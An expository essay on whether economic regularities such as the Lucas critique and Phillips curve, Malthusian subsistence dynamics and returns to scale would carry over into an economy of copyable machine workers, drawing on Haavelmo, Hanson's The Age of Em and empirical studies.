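# Which social science regularities are sturdy enough to extrapolate into AI-transformed worlds

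## What it takes for a social regularity to survive a change of era

A social regularity is a pattern in social data, quantitative or qualitative, that recurs across places or periods. For example, wages tend to follow productivity. For most of history, populations tended to grow until living standards stopped rising. In many countries, the largest city has roughly twice as many people as the second largest. Economists, demographers and geographers have documented many such patterns, and forecasters rely on them to describe situations that nobody has yet observed.

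Anyone forecasting growth or wages in an economy where machines do most of the work has to take premises from the human past, which is the only source of data. The fullest attempt so far is Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016), which applies standard results from economics and neighboring fields to a society of copied human minds. But every pattern in the record comes from societies whose workers were human beings, who take about twenty years to raise and train and cannot be copied. Only some of these patterns depend on that fact, and a forecaster cannot tell which ones from the data alone.

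### Four kinds of regularity

Forecasters often use the word "law" for very different things. Some of these are accounting identities, which are true by definition. For example, total spending in an economy equals the stock of money multiplied by its velocity, the number of times an average unit of money changes hands in a year. This is always true because economists define velocity as spending divided by the stock of money. No technology could make the equation false, but it predicts nothing without an added claim about behavior, such as that velocity stays steady, and that claim can fail. A forecaster who adds such a claim without noticing treats it as if it were as certain as the identity.

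Other regularities are statistical patterns that many different processes generate. Adult heights follow a bell curve because each height is the sum of many small, largely independent influences, and such sums take that shape almost regardless of what the influences are. Similarly, a wide range of random growth processes can produce a few very large cities or firms and many small ones. Patterns like these have a decent chance of surviving a change of era because they depend little on the details of the process behind them. For the same reason, they are poor evidence for any particular explanation and leave most of a forecaster's questions unanswered.

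Other regularities follow from optimizing behavior under scarcity. When the price of something rises, buyers use less of it. A firm keeps hiring until one more worker would bring in no more than that worker costs. This reasoning requires only scarcity and an agent, human or not, that weighs costs against benefits reasonably consistently. It assumes nothing about human biology, which makes it attractive for extrapolating to AI-transformed worlds, but the specific results economists derive from it usually require further assumptions that do involve human biology.

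Historical trends with no agreed cause are the most tempting to extrapolate and the hardest to defend extrapolating. Moore's law is one example. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) describes it in economic terms as a doubling of the efficiency of microprocessors every two years, and it has held approximately for more than half a century. The Kaldor facts, which include the roughly constant growth rate of output per person and the roughly constant labor share in industrial economies, also belong in this category as long as economists disagree about why they held.

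Some regularities are hard to sort because their wording is ambiguous. "Wages follow productivity" can mean that each firm pays a worker what that worker adds, which is a claim about optimizing. It can also mean that average pay and output per person have risen together in most rich countries, which is a trend. One can easily hold without the other, as a later example shows.

### The throttle and the engine

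*The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (Haavelmo, 1944) uses the example of a car to explain why accuracy is not enough. If an engineer records the car's top speed on a flat, dry road for each position of the gas pedal, the resulting curve may be accurate enough to drive by. But the curve does not explain the car's inner mechanism, and it may fail at any time if some working part changes. The laws of friction and thermodynamics, by contrast, describe parts of the mechanism whatever happens in the other parts. Haavelmo said that such laws have a high degree of autonomy and that the pedal curve has very little. The term came from a 1938 memorandum by Ragnar Frisch.

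Formally, a relationship is more autonomous the larger the share of conceivable economic structures in which it holds, with structures weighted by their importance or credibility. Nobody can compute this share, because nobody has a list of the possible economies. Haavelmo admitted this, writing that constructing autonomous relations is "a matter of intuition and factual knowledge; it is an art."

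The definition does separate autonomy from persistence. Whether a relationship has persisted is a fact about the past, and it depends on which changes happened to occur. A relationship can hold for a century without being autonomous if nothing it depends on changes during that time.

Fragile relationships can even fit the data better than sturdy ones. In Haavelmo's example, demand for a good truly depends on its price and buyers' income, both relative to the cost of living. If all of these happen to move along smooth paths over the sample years, an analyst may find that a simpler, linear equation in the same variables fits very well. That equation results from the real demand function and the accidental paths together, so it fails at the first price change that departs from those paths. Haavelmo called this a confluent relation. It never has more autonomy than the relationships it comes from,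 and usually it has less. He also warned that researchers who find that a few variables suffice tend to discard the parts of the theory that could have explained the next break.

This matters for machine labor because no employer in any data set collected so far could copy a worker. A regression cannot estimate the effect of a condition that never varies, so a pattern may depend entirely on workers being impossible to copy without the statistics showing it.

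### The Lucas critique and the Phillips curve

Haavelmo's point applies to any mechanism, but the American economist Robert Lucas gave a reason to expect economic relationships in particular to lack autonomy: they depend on the decisions of people who look ahead. The large forecasting models of the 1960s and 1970s described next year's economy as a function of this year's economy, government policy, random shocks and a list of fixed coefficients. To compare two policies, an analyst ran the model once for each, using the same coefficients. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, objected that the coefficients summarize decisions by households and firms, which depend on what they expect the government to do, so changing the policy rule also changes the coefficients.

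The effect can be large. In one of Lucas's examples, a government offers firms a tax credit for investment. If firms believe the credit is permanent, it works like a lasting cut in the price of equipment, but if they expect it to come and go, they hurry to buy while it is available. With the cost of capital and depreciation rate that Lucas took from earlier work, the response is about seven times as large in the extreme transitory case as in the permanent one.

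Lucas's best-known case is the Phillips curve. In 1958 A. W. Phillips reported that British wages had risen faster in years of low unemployment. Other economists found similar patterns between inflation and unemployment, and many concluded that a government could have permanently lower unemployment if it accepted somewhat higher inflation. Lucas showed how the pattern could be real without giving governments that option.

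In his model each producer sees the price of its own good but not the general price level. When that price goes up, there are two possibilities. Demand may have shifted toward this good, which is a reason to produce more, or all prices may be rising, which is no reason at all. The producer cannot tell them apart and so attributes part of the rise to each. Added up over all producers, and written in terms of inflation, this gives

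output = trend output + s × (inflation − expected inflation)

where s depends on how strongly producers respond to a price advantage they believe in, and on how large a part of past price surprises came from shifts between goods as opposed to movements of all prices together.

In an invented example, s is 0.5 and inflation varies around an average of 2 percent, which everyone has come to expect. Output is 1 percent above trend in a year with 4 percent inflation and 1 percent below in a year with none. An economist who plots thirty such years will find a steady upward slope and may conclude that each extra point of inflation raises output by half a percent. But if the government then holds inflation at 4 percent permanently, people learn to expect it, the surprise disappears, and output returns to trend while inflation stays at 4 percent. Also, if the general price level becomes more erratic,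 producers attribute less of any price rise to their own market, so s itself falls and the slope flattens.

Events seemed to bear this out. US inflation peaked at 12 percent in December 1974 and at more than 14 percent in March 1980, while unemployment climbed to about 9 percent in 1975. *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) says the curve seemed to have disappeared from the data. The curve looks even less stable in a longer British record. *What a Puzzle! Unravelling Why UK Phillips Curves were Unstable* (Castle and Hendry, 2024) measures how much wage growth changed with each extra point of unemployment. The slope was −0.67 in 1861–1913, −1.30 in 1914–45, +2.14 in 1946–80, +0.53 in 1981–2011 and −0.27 in 2012–21. The 1946–80 period includes the years when economists were recommending the menu.

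Textbooks tend to treat Lucas's mechanism as a more settled explanation for the curve's breakdown than it is. Alogoskoufis and Smith, in *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, found that British and American wage equations shifted when the process behind price inflation changed. The two major shifts came when the classical gold standard ended in 1914 and when the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates collapsed in the late 1960s, as Lucas's argument would predict. But the US central bank also made a very clear change of policy in October 1979, when it turned sharply against inflation. Blanchard, in *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, found that this had little direct effect on the American curve, at least until 1982.

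Castle and Hendry argue that the simple curve leaves out too much, a diagnosis closer to Haavelmo's demand example. Their equation explains real wages by productivity, past wage levels, inflation and unemployment, and its coefficients stay constant from 1862 to 2021. Once they correct for the other influences, wage growth falls by about 0.7 points for each point of unemployment, in essentially the same way in every period. This constancy is impressive, but it relies partly on seven terms that stand for particular dates, including shifts around the Second World War and in 2012 that the economic variables do not explain. *Comment on "The long-run determinants of UK wages, 1860-2004"* (2009) also objected to an earlier version of the equation, arguing that the link between wages and unemployment did seem to take different forms in different periods.

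### Does a good theory make a relationship stable?

Lucas's critics argued that his work does not justify trusting only relationships that follow from optimizing behavior, and up to a point Lucas agreed. A deduction can be valid but matter little in practice if people are slow to notice a change of policy or have no reason to care about it. *Reacting to the Lucas Critique*, by Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues, quotes the French economist Edmond Malinvaud to the effect that Lucas's small models showed only a possibility. It also quotes Lucas himself, writing with Thomas Sargent in 1979, who granted that whether a model is structural (whether its coefficients stay the same when policy changes) is an empirical question.

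Carlo Favero and David Hendry tested this in 1992 with British data on the demand for money, meaning how much money people and firms choose to hold. Expected inflation affects that choice because inflation reduces the value of money, and expected inflation should depend on how the authorities supply money. So if people forecast in the way Lucas assumed, a break in the rule for supplying money should also cause a break in the equation for money demand. Favero and Hendry found a break in the supply rule but not in the demand equation, and concluded that people were not forecasting in that way.

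Farmer (2002), in *Why Does Data Reject the Lucas Critique?*, accepts the finding but disputes the conclusion. People might forecast well in normal times and fall back on rules of thumb for a while after a change of regime. Or several different sets of expectations might each prove correct if everyone held them, in which case the tight link between policy and behavior need not appear at all. Farmer also notes that other economists consider the test weak in small samples.

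Hendry's own later work gives some reason to share that worry. *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique* (Hendry, 2000) simulates a small economy governed by four coefficients, three of which change sign halfway through 120 observations. Standard tests detected the break less than a quarter of the time. Shifts in a variable's average level are easy to detect, however, and Hendry argues that they are the usual cause of forecast failure. He counts this against Lucas, because a model can then forecast badly while its account of behavior remains sound. The low detection rate in the simulation also means that failing to find a break is weaker evidence of stability than it sounds.

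The wider record is mixed. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, went through the journal articles that cite Lucas's paper and found virtually no empirical evidence for the critique. Ericsson, Hendry and Prestwich (1997), in *The Demand for Broad Money in the United Kingdom, 1878-1993*, report constant coefficients for British money demand across more than a century, given suitable measures of credit deregulation and of what people forgo by holding money. In the United States, a 1992 equation by Baba, Hendry and Starr explained money demand after earlier versions had failed. But *The Predictive Failure of the Baba, Hendry and Starr Model of M1* (1998) reproduced its results for the original years and found that it broke down completely when the sample was extended.

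Neither a respectable theory nor a long record of fitting the data guarantees that a relationship is autonomous, meaning that it will hold when the conditions around it change. The best evidence of autonomy is probably that the relationship has already survived changes that should have broken it, together with an explanation of why it survived. Even this evidence covers only the kinds of change that have already occurred.

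### The machine-labor scenario

The change considered here is the arrival of machine labor, meaning work done by AI systems and robots that can replace human workers in most tasks. Firms can copy the software and build the hardware, and a machine worker costs what its computing and hardware cost. The scenario has no set date, and some jobs may stay with people because customers want a person or because the machine is too expensive.

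The main difference from every earlier economy is how quickly the supply of workers can grow. If demand for nurses doubles, new ones take years to train, and the total number of people hardly changes. The supply of machine workers can grow as fast as factories can make chips and robots, and a skill learned by one system is immediately available to every copy.

Korinek writes the limiting case as a production function, a rule that gives the output obtainable from any combination of inputs:

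Y = A F(K, L + M)

Y is output, A the level of technology, K ordinary capital such as buildings and equipment, L human workers and M machines that do the same work. The argument depends on adding L and M, which makes machines and people perfect substitutes, so for a given A and K, output depends only on their sum. This assumption is stronger than saying machines can do "most tasks", and the equation leaves out land and anything else in fixed supply, so it works better as a reference point than as a forecast.

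In this small example, technology doesn't change, and output is the square root of equipment times workers, counting people and machine workers together. The last column gives the marginal product of labor, which is the extra output from one more worker with all else fixed. In a competitive market, that is roughly what an employer will pay.

| | Equipment | People | Machine workers | Output | Marginal product of labor |
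|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before machine labor | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Machine workers arrive | 100 | 100 | 300 | 200 | 0.25 |
| Equipment catches up | 400 | 100 | 300 | 400 | 0.50 |

When the machine workers arrive, output doubles and the wage halves, because four workers now share the equipment that one had before. Once firms have built enough equipment to match, the wage returns to its starting point and output per person is four times what it was.

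Only part of "wages follow productivity" survives in the table. Every employer pays the marginal product throughout, so the claim about optimizing holds, but pay no longer rises with output per person. That trend was a confluent relation in Haavelmo's sense, the joint result of employers' behavior and the fact that people did all the labor.

The size of such effects depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. It is the percentage change in the ratio in which firms use two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. In the example, the elasticity between people and machine workers is infinite, because either can do the work. Between workers and equipment it is one, so quadrupling the number of workers per unit of equipment cuts a worker's marginal product, relative to that of a unit of equipment, to a quarter of what it was.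 If the elasticity were above one, economists would call the inputs gross substitutes, and the relative marginal product would fall less. If it were below one, they would call them gross complements, and it would fall more, because extra workers are of little use without equipment to work with. Much of the disagreement between forecasts of an automated economy comes from different guesses about elasticities like these, for combinations of inputs that no one has yet seen in the relevant proportions.

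### Four questions for every regularity

A century of data from a few rich countries is weaker evidence that a pattern will survive a change of era than a shorter record that spans farming and industrial societies, and market and planned economies. The more varied record better tests whether the pattern holds when conditions change.

A social regularity often has several explanations that fit the past equally well, but they may have completely different implications for a world with machine labor. In that case, the regularity can't support a forecast until someone can choose between the explanations.

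If a regularity's cause depends on something true of humans but not of machines, extrapolating it to an AI-transformed world requires a new argument. For example, people age, sleep, get bored, live in one place at a time, and have children for reasons other than profit.

A regularity that carries over helps with forecasting only if it rules out some outcomes, and some very sturdy ones rule out almost none. For example, the equation linking money and spending is compatible with any growth rate and any wage.

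The Phillips curve does badly on nearly all of these criteria. Its slope has changed sign within one country, and economists still dispute why. Lucas's version attributes the curve to producers' confusion about prices, which software with better information might not share. Other versions attribute it to the bargaining position of people who fear losing their jobs, and a machine whose owner can switch it off has no obvious equivalent. The curve did rule out high inflation together with high unemployment, but both occurred in the 1970s.

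## Malthusian population growth and subsistence wages

Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, argued in 1798 that population growth would eventually use up any gain in living standards. For most of history he seems to have been roughly right. Madsen, Robertson and Ye point out in *Taking Malthus seriously* (VoxEU) that the average European in Napoleon's time was little better off than the average person in the Roman Empire. His model has described people poorly over the last two centuries, but some economists think it will describe machine workers much better, because their owners can copy them whenever it is profitable.

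### Why better technology produced more people

In the model, income per person falls as population rises on a fixed amount of land, because each extra farmer has a smaller plot or worse soil. This is the crowding effect. In the population response, numbers grow when income is above the subsistence wage and shrink when it is below. The subsistence wage just covers the cost of supporting a worker and raising a replacement. Malthus thought the response worked through both births and deaths. Poorer people, he argued, marry later and have fewer children (the preventive check), and they die younger (the positive check).

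Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, write the crowding effect (with some symbols changed here) as

Y = (A × X)^a × L^(1−a)

where Y is output, A is technology, X is land, L is the number of workers, and a is a number between zero and one that measures how much land matters. Dividing by L gives income per worker, (A × X / L)^a, which falls as L rises. Each worker spends a fixed share b of income on children, and a child costs c to raise, so a worker with income y has b × y / c children. For simplicity each child has only one parent, so the population holds steady when every worker has exactly one child. That happens when

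y = c / b

Technology and land do not appear in this equation. They affect the size of the equilibrium population, but not its standard of living.

Suppose that a is one half, that workers spend a fifth of their income on children, and that a child costs 2 units of grain to raise. Resting income is then 2 / 0.2 = 10 units. If A × X is 10,000, the country settles at 100 workers. Then a better plow doubles A × X.

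| | Workers | Income per worker | Children per worker | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plow | 100 | 10.0 | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| First generation with it | 100 | 14.1 | 1.41 | 1,414 |
| Second generation | 141 | 11.9 | 1.19 | 1,682 |
| Third generation | 168 | 10.9 | 1.09 | 1,834 |
| Fourth generation | 183 | 10.4 | 1.04 | 1,915 |
| In the end | 200 | 10.0 | 1.00 | 2,000 |

The first generation with the plow is 41 percent richer than its parents. It raises more children, and as they crowd the land, roughly half of the remaining gain disappears with each later generation. The population ends up twice as large as it was before the plow, with the same income per person.

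"Subsistence" is a slightly misleading word for this resting point, which can be well above starvation. If people want fewer children, b is lower and resting income is higher. *The Malthusian Trap*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong, notes that Malthus came to accept that subsistence income varied between countries. The model also has the grim implication that anything that makes it easier to raise a child to adulthood, such as cleaner water, lowers the income at which the population stops growing.

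### Land, population and income before 1500

If the Malthusian model is right, countries with better land or better technology before the Industrial Revolution should have had more people per square kilometer but not richer people. Ashraf and Galor tested this for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 CE. Because large populations may themselves produce more inventions, they measured technology indirectly, by how long ago a country's inhabitants had taken up farming, reasoning that an early start led to earlier writing, cities and metalwork. As a further check, they predicted when farming began from the number of wild plant and animal species in the region that could be domesticated.

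In 1500, across 147 countries, a country with 1 percent more years of farming behind it had 1.09 percent higher population density, and 1 percent more productive land went with 0.58 percent higher density. Income figures exist for only 31 of these countries. Among those, 1 percent more years of farming went with 1.34 percent higher density but only 0.16 percent higher income, and 1 percent more productive land went with 0.58 percent higher density but only 0.04 percent higher income. Neither income effect was statistically distinguishable from zero, and the results for two earlier dates were similar.

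This is good evidence that most of the benefit of better land went into larger populations. The result for technology is less precise than it looks. With 31 countries and a standard error of 0.14, the true effect of early farming on income could be as high as about 0.4, nearly a third of the effect on density. The income figures are also historians' reconstructions. Ashraf and Galor worried that a Malthusian view of the past might have influenced these figures, but their results held up when they gave more weight to the better-documented countries.

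Comparing countries at one date also cannot show how long the adjustment takes. In the plow example it takes a few generations, but only because a 1 percent rise in income brings 1 percent more surviving children.

### English wages after the Black Death

The plague that reached England in 1348 killed about 40 percent of Europe's population and left the land and most of the tools intact. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2022) reports that a city's death rate was not correlated with its size, density or potential for trade, which makes the plague close to a natural experiment.

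The plague first caused chaos in England, and real wages fell by about 20 percent in two years. They then rose until the middle of the 15th century, and fell again as the population recovered. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) measured how population affected wages by comparing the 1340s with the 1360s, leaving out the 1350s because a new law was holding wages down. A population 10 percent smaller went with wages roughly 7 percent higher. Over three centuries of plague and recovery, England moved along a single curve relating wages to population and back again, so that by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300.

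Other evidence makes the crowding effect look less universal. English output per person rose less than wages did, which Jedwab and colleagues attribute partly to the plague's damage to trade and specialization. People also took more holidays, so yearly incomes rose less than daily wages. In Spain, both wages and output per person fell until the end of the century. Spain had plenty of land and few people to work it even before the plague, so losing people brought little relief and a good deal of disruption. The crowding effect seems to hold only where land is scarce.

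The earlier relationship between wages and population in England broke down from the 17th century, and the two began to rise together. Bouscasse and colleagues read this as the start of productivity growth, which they estimate was zero before 1600, about 2 percent per decade from 1600 to 1800, and about 5 percent per decade from 1810 to 1860. This dating assumes that employers paid workers their marginal product or a steady fraction of it. If employers' power over workers was slowly weakening, some of the apparent productivity growth was instead workers receiving a larger share of their marginal product, though Bouscasse and colleagues expect that bias to be small.

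### A weak and slow population response

The English evidence for the population response is much weaker. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that doubling real income added only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade to population growth. At that rate, England needed 354 years to recover half the population lost in a plague if people worked the same number of days every year, or 116 years if the number of days could change. Under the assumption of constant working days, the data are consistent with no population response at all.

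Deseau (2023), in *Speed of Convergence in a Malthusian World*, gets similar numbers with a different approach, estimating a half-life of 112 years for England and around 120 years for a typical country. Some countries adjusted faster, including Spain, with a half-life under 50 years. Madsen and colleagues find much faster adjustment in data for 17 European countries between 900 and 1870, with incomes closing 2 to 3 percent of the gap to their resting level each year. They report this as a half-life of 11 or 12 years, but a rate of 2 to 3 percent implies about 23 to 35 years. Deseau objects that they filled gaps in the historical record by interpolation. The slower estimates seem more believable, since adjustment works through marriages, births and deaths, which take a generation or more to change the number of workers.

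Other researchers have looked for the response directly in records of births and deaths. Nicolini (2006), in *Was Malthus Right?*, used yearly English figures from 1541 to 1840. High wages may reduce deaths, but many deaths also raise wages. To separate these effects, Nicolini relied partly on the fact that a change in wages cannot affect births until at least nine months later. He found that deaths stopped responding to wages during the 17th century. Births rose with wages, as Malthus had assumed, until sometime before 1740, and after 1740 higher wages went with fewer births. *The Preventive Check in Medieval and Pre-industrial England* finds more support for Malthus in parish records, where marriages and births did respond to living standards after 1540. In Germany, Pfister and Fertig (2020) found a fairly stable preventive check from 1730 to 1870, while the response of deaths had largely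 disappeared by the 1810s.

A weak response also changes where wages come to rest. In the plow example technology improves once and then stops. If it keeps improving, population is always trying to catch up, and wages settle above the level they would otherwise reach. In the model of Bouscasse and colleagues,

log of resting wage = g / (a × e) + constant

where g is productivity growth per decade, a is again the importance of land, and e is how strongly population growth responds to income. With their estimates for England before industrialization, growth of 3 percent per decade doubles the resting wage and growth of 6 percent quadruples it. So the model can accommodate long golden ages such as those of ancient Greece, Song China and the Dutch Republic, which critics have often cited against it.

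DeLong (2026), in *Hoisted from the Archives*, simulates an economy that is Malthusian by construction but also subject to random plagues and good harvests. In one run, living standards rise for 500 years, crash, and then change little for another 400. DeLong was answering a skeptic who saw no tendency in the historical record for incomes to settle near subsistence, and the simulation shows that such a record is compatible with the Malthusian model.

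But if the model is compatible with 500 years of rising living standards, it rules out very little over any period a forecaster is likely to care about. With a half-life between 116 and 354 years, only about 9 to 26 percent of the gap between wages and their long-run level closes in fifty years. In 1400, knowing whether the plague would return would have helped more in predicting English wages in 1450 than knowing the model perfectly.

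### The fertility decline and Caplan's objection

The Malthusian era ended for good because the relationship between income and fertility turned negative in the late 19th and 20th centuries. Bouscasse and colleagues mention two likely reasons. Education became more valuable, so parents with more money spent it on schooling a few children well instead of raising many. Women also gained more say within marriage. Nearly all rich countries now have too few births to keep their populations steady without immigration.

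In the model, wages no longer fall back when people respond to higher incomes by having fewer children, because population growth doesn't erode the gains from new technology. Population growth was also starting to reduce incomes less, because coal replaced firewood and draft animals, both of which needed a lot of land. Together with faster productivity growth, these changes allowed income per person to rise about tenfold in two centuries.

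In a 2016 Econlib review of Hanson's book, the economist Bryan Caplan calls the Malthusian model "a colossal failure for centuries" as an account of biological human beings. That is a fair judgment of its record since about 1800, and arguably since earlier in England. The model's conclusion still follows from its two relationships, but one of them, the population response, depended on what parents wanted. That response had held, weakly, through wars, plagues and changes of religion. Its persistence would have looked like good evidence of autonomy in Haavelmo's sense, but none of those changes had made it worthwhile for parents to pay for ten years of school.

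Caplan concludes that the Malthusian model "finally comes into its own" once human minds can be copied like software. He may well be right, because the model failed in its assumptions about how many children people would have, and the number of machine workers does not depend on anyone's wish for a family.

### Copying until the profit is gone

*The Age of Em* applies the Malthusian argument to brain emulations, or ems, which are computer models of particular human brains. The argument applies at least as well to other AI systems that can do a worker's job. If an extra machine worker produces more per hour than it costs to run, its owner can make money by running another copy. Each new copy adds to the supply of that kind of work and lowers its price, so owners keep copying until an hour of work sells for about what it costs to run the machine for an hour. If hardware is scarce, owners can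 also close the gap by bidding up the price of computing, which raises the cost of running each machine.

This example uses invented figures. A machine bookkeeper costs $2 an hour in computing, electricity and upkeep. Human bookkeepers earn $30 an hour and supply 1 million hours a month, and for simplicity they keep working those hours even if their pay changes. Customers always spend $30 million a month on bookkeeping, so the price of an hour is $30 million divided by the number of hours on offer. The first firm with a machine bookkeeper can charge almost $30 an hour and keep almost $28 of it, which gives the firm and its rivals a strong incentive to run more copies.

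| Limit on copies | Machine hours per month | Price of an hour | Surplus over running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machines yet | 0 | $30 | none |
| Chips for 2 million hours | 2 million | $10 | $8 |
| Permits for 5 million hours | 5 million | $5 | $3 |
| No limit | 14 million | $2 | $0 |

The last row shows Hanson's case. He expects the same to happen to almost every kind of skill, since an owner can copy an excellent lawyer as easily as a janitor. Jobs that take more training would still pay more, but most of the extra pay for talent would disappear.

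The adjustment would also be far quicker than anything in the English data, so machine workers would have almost no golden ages. Hanson thinks an economy of ems, including its workers, could eventually double in size within weeks, which would mean a very large e in the formula for the resting wage. If the number of machine workers responded to pay a hundred times as strongly as the English population did, productivity growth of 6 percent per decade would raise their resting pay by about 1.4 percent, whereas it quadrupled the wage of English workers.

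With machines, technology also changes the level where wages settle, because that level is the cost of hardware and power, which falls as chips improve. For people, it was the cost of raising a child, which better plows did not change. If running an AI bookkeeper for an hour costs $1 next year, the price of an hour of bookkeeping will move toward $1.

### What the argument assumes

Hanson's conclusion holds only if anyone who can make money by supplying machine workers is free to do so, copying is cheap, the copies are close substitutes for each other and for the workers they replace, and nobody caps the number of copies. In the passage Caplan quotes, Hanson explicitly assumes that enough ems are willing to be copied and that they have not organized to avoid competing with each other. With AI systems, the owners usually decide whether to make copies, so the assumption about organizing applies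 to the owners.

Free entry is probably the easiest of the four to doubt. A developer may spend an enormous amount on training a system before selling an hour of its work. If competition pushes the price down to running cost, the developer never recovers that money, so either fewer firms enter or the price stays somewhat above running cost. In the bookkeeping example, a single owner would stop copying well before the price fell to $2. Hanson expects plenty of rivals, and estimates that once 1,000 people have had their brains scanned and 1,000 useful adjustments to those minds exist, almost all wages will be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. In the example, that range extends up to $8, which excludes the $30 wage but not the $5 price in the row with permits. If only three owners had capable AI systems and all watched each other's prices, the price might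 never fall into that range.

Copying software costs almost nothing, but every running copy needs chips and power, plus a robot for physical work. New chip factories take years to build. In the meantime, the price of an hour's work stays high and whoever owns the chips collects the difference, as in the row where chips allow only 2 million hours. This objection is strong for the first years of machine labor and weakens as factories expand, unless the supply of some hardware ingredient cannot grow. That ingredient would then be a fixed factor, like land in the Malthusian model.

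The machines must also be able to do the same job. Some customers will want a human teacher or priest, and some work depends on knowing a particular firm and the people in it. Licensing can also keep machines out of work they are able to do. If the law requires a human doctor's signature on a prescription, a million copies of a machine doctor will not make the signature cheaper. In such cases the copying argument applies to only part of the work, and the rest may become the expensive part.

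Finally, governments could limit the number of copies. Hanson accepts that this would work but thinks it would take strong global coordination and a lot of surveillance, because if one country set a limit, the work would move elsewhere. He may be too pessimistic about the surveillance, since a cap on hardware should be easier to enforce than a cap on copying. Files are easy to hide, but large data centers fill whole buildings and use a great deal of electricity. Coordination between countries looks like the harder problem. A cap would also make the right to run machines valuable. In the row with permits, each permitted hour is worth $3 to the permit holder, so holders would have a reason to defend the cap, though everyone else would have a reason to cheat.

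The copying argument improves on the human version of the Malthusian model because it doesn't depend on how machines feel about having descendants. It requires only that owners respond to profit, which they have done under many different institutions. These objections concern how many sellers there are, how fast they can build, and what the law allows, which economists already study in markets for drugs, taxis and electricity.

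### A rental price is not a wage

In the unlimited case, the $2 is a rental price, the amount a user pays a machine's owner for an hour of its work. Hanson can speak of wages because his ems are people of a sort, who may own themselves and buy their own computing time. He adds that they could be poor in this sense without ever being hungry or in pain. For an AI system that a company owns, the "population" is a stock of equipment, and its growth is an investment decision.

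A human bookkeeper competing with the machines for identical work would also get $2 an hour, regardless of what it costs a person to live. The machine's owner breaks even at $2 and can continue indefinitely, but someone who depends on that wage may not be able to pay for food and a room. If the price falls below $2, owners switch machines off until it recovers, perhaps the same afternoon. In Malthus's model, human wages that were too low recovered through later marriages and earlier deaths, which took a century or more in England. The copying argument therefore gives a fairly definite prediction for the price of machine labor in a competitive market, but it leaves open whether human wages would fall below subsistence, since people may find other work that machines do less well.

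## Returns to scale in production

Land held incomes down in Malthus's model because it was the one input that could not grow. Returns to scale describe what happens to output when every input grows in the same proportion. If a bakery doubles its ovens, flour, floor space and bakers and gets twice as many loaves, it has constant returns. If it gets more than twice as many, returns are increasing, and if it gets less than twice as many, they are decreasing. Economists usually express this as a single number, the percentage by which output rises when all inputs rise by 1 percent. Doubling every input multiplies output by 2.13 if that number is 1.09, and by 1.97 if it is 0.98.

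Returns to a single input differ from returns to scale. A bakery that doubles its bakers but not its ovens will probably get fewer than twice as many loaves, even if it has constant returns to scale. In the Malthusian plow example, doubling land and workers together would have doubled the harvest, but doubling the workers on the same land raised it by only 41 percent. Forecasts of very fast growth under machine labor mostly come from assuming that labor becomes an input firms can double whenever they like.

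### The replication argument

The main reason to expect constant returns is an argument that needs almost no data. If a factory makes 1,000 cars a week, a second factory on an identical site, with the same equipment, equally skilled workers and the same supplies, should also make 1,000. Output might even more than double, because the two factories can share a design department and their workers can specialize more narrowly. So returns to scale should be at least one, and a measured figure below one suggests that some input did not double.

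The argument is weakest in assuming that every input can be copied. There may be no second site beside the harbor, and the founder who runs the first factory cannot also spend all day at the second. A single firm can usually get around such shortages by buying land or hiring workers away from somebody else, but a whole economy can't. To double its output by replication, a country would need twice as many people, twice as much farmland and twice as much copper ore.

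Machine labor removes the first of these obstacles. It also makes the replication argument apply more literally than before, since an owner could copy the very manager who made the first factory work. Farmland and ore still can't be copied. The argument doesn't depend on human biology, so it should survive the arrival of machine workers, but a forecaster who leaves out an input that can't be copied will get the wrong answer.

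### Estimates from modern firms

Returns to scale are hard to measure. Well-run firms get more out of the same inputs and also tend to grow large, so a simple comparison of large and small firms overstates the benefits of size. The choice of data matters too. The economist Robert Hall had found increasing returns in US manufacturing using data on value added (output minus purchased materials and energy). In *Constant Returns and Small Markups in U.S. Manufacturing*, Basu and Fernald (1993) showed that value added gives biased estimates when firms have some power over their prices. Using data on total output, they found close to constant returns. *Production function regressions, returns to scale, and externalities* (1996) also found close to constant returns in the typical manufacturing industry.

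*Returns to Scale in U.S. Production* (Basu and Fernald, 1997) again found roughly constant returns in a typical American industry, but the estimates rose when industries were grouped together. Basu and Fernald attribute this to differences between industries. If those with higher returns expand most in a boom, total output rises by more than the average industry's returns would suggest, even if production methods stay the same. *Returns to Scale in U.S. Production, Redux* (Ahmad, Fernald and Khan, 2019) repeated the analysis for the most recent 30 years and found constant or slightly decreasing returns.

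They also checked the result against profits, using the identity

returns to scale = markup × (1 − profit share of revenue)

where the markup is price divided by the cost of making one more unit. Suppose profits are a tenth of revenue. A markup of 1.12 then implies returns of about 1.01, while a markup of 1.40 implies 1.26. Ahmad and colleagues estimate a markup of about 12 percent, against 15 to 40 percent in other recent work, and argue that the larger figures would require strongly increasing returns that the aggregate data do not show.

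The widest evidence comes from *Returns to scale* (McAdam, Meinen and colleagues, 2024), which uses the accounts of more than two million firms in Belgium, France, Italy, Portugal and Spain from 2008 to 2018. Returns averaged 0.98 and ranged from 0.74 to 1.18 across industries, with about a third of industries clearly below one. But firms report revenue, not quantities, and when a firm has to cut its price to sell more, its revenue rises more slowly than its output. When McAdam and colleagues allowed for this, the range narrowed to between 0.98 and 1.08 and nearly all the decreasing returns disappeared, much as the replication argument predicts.

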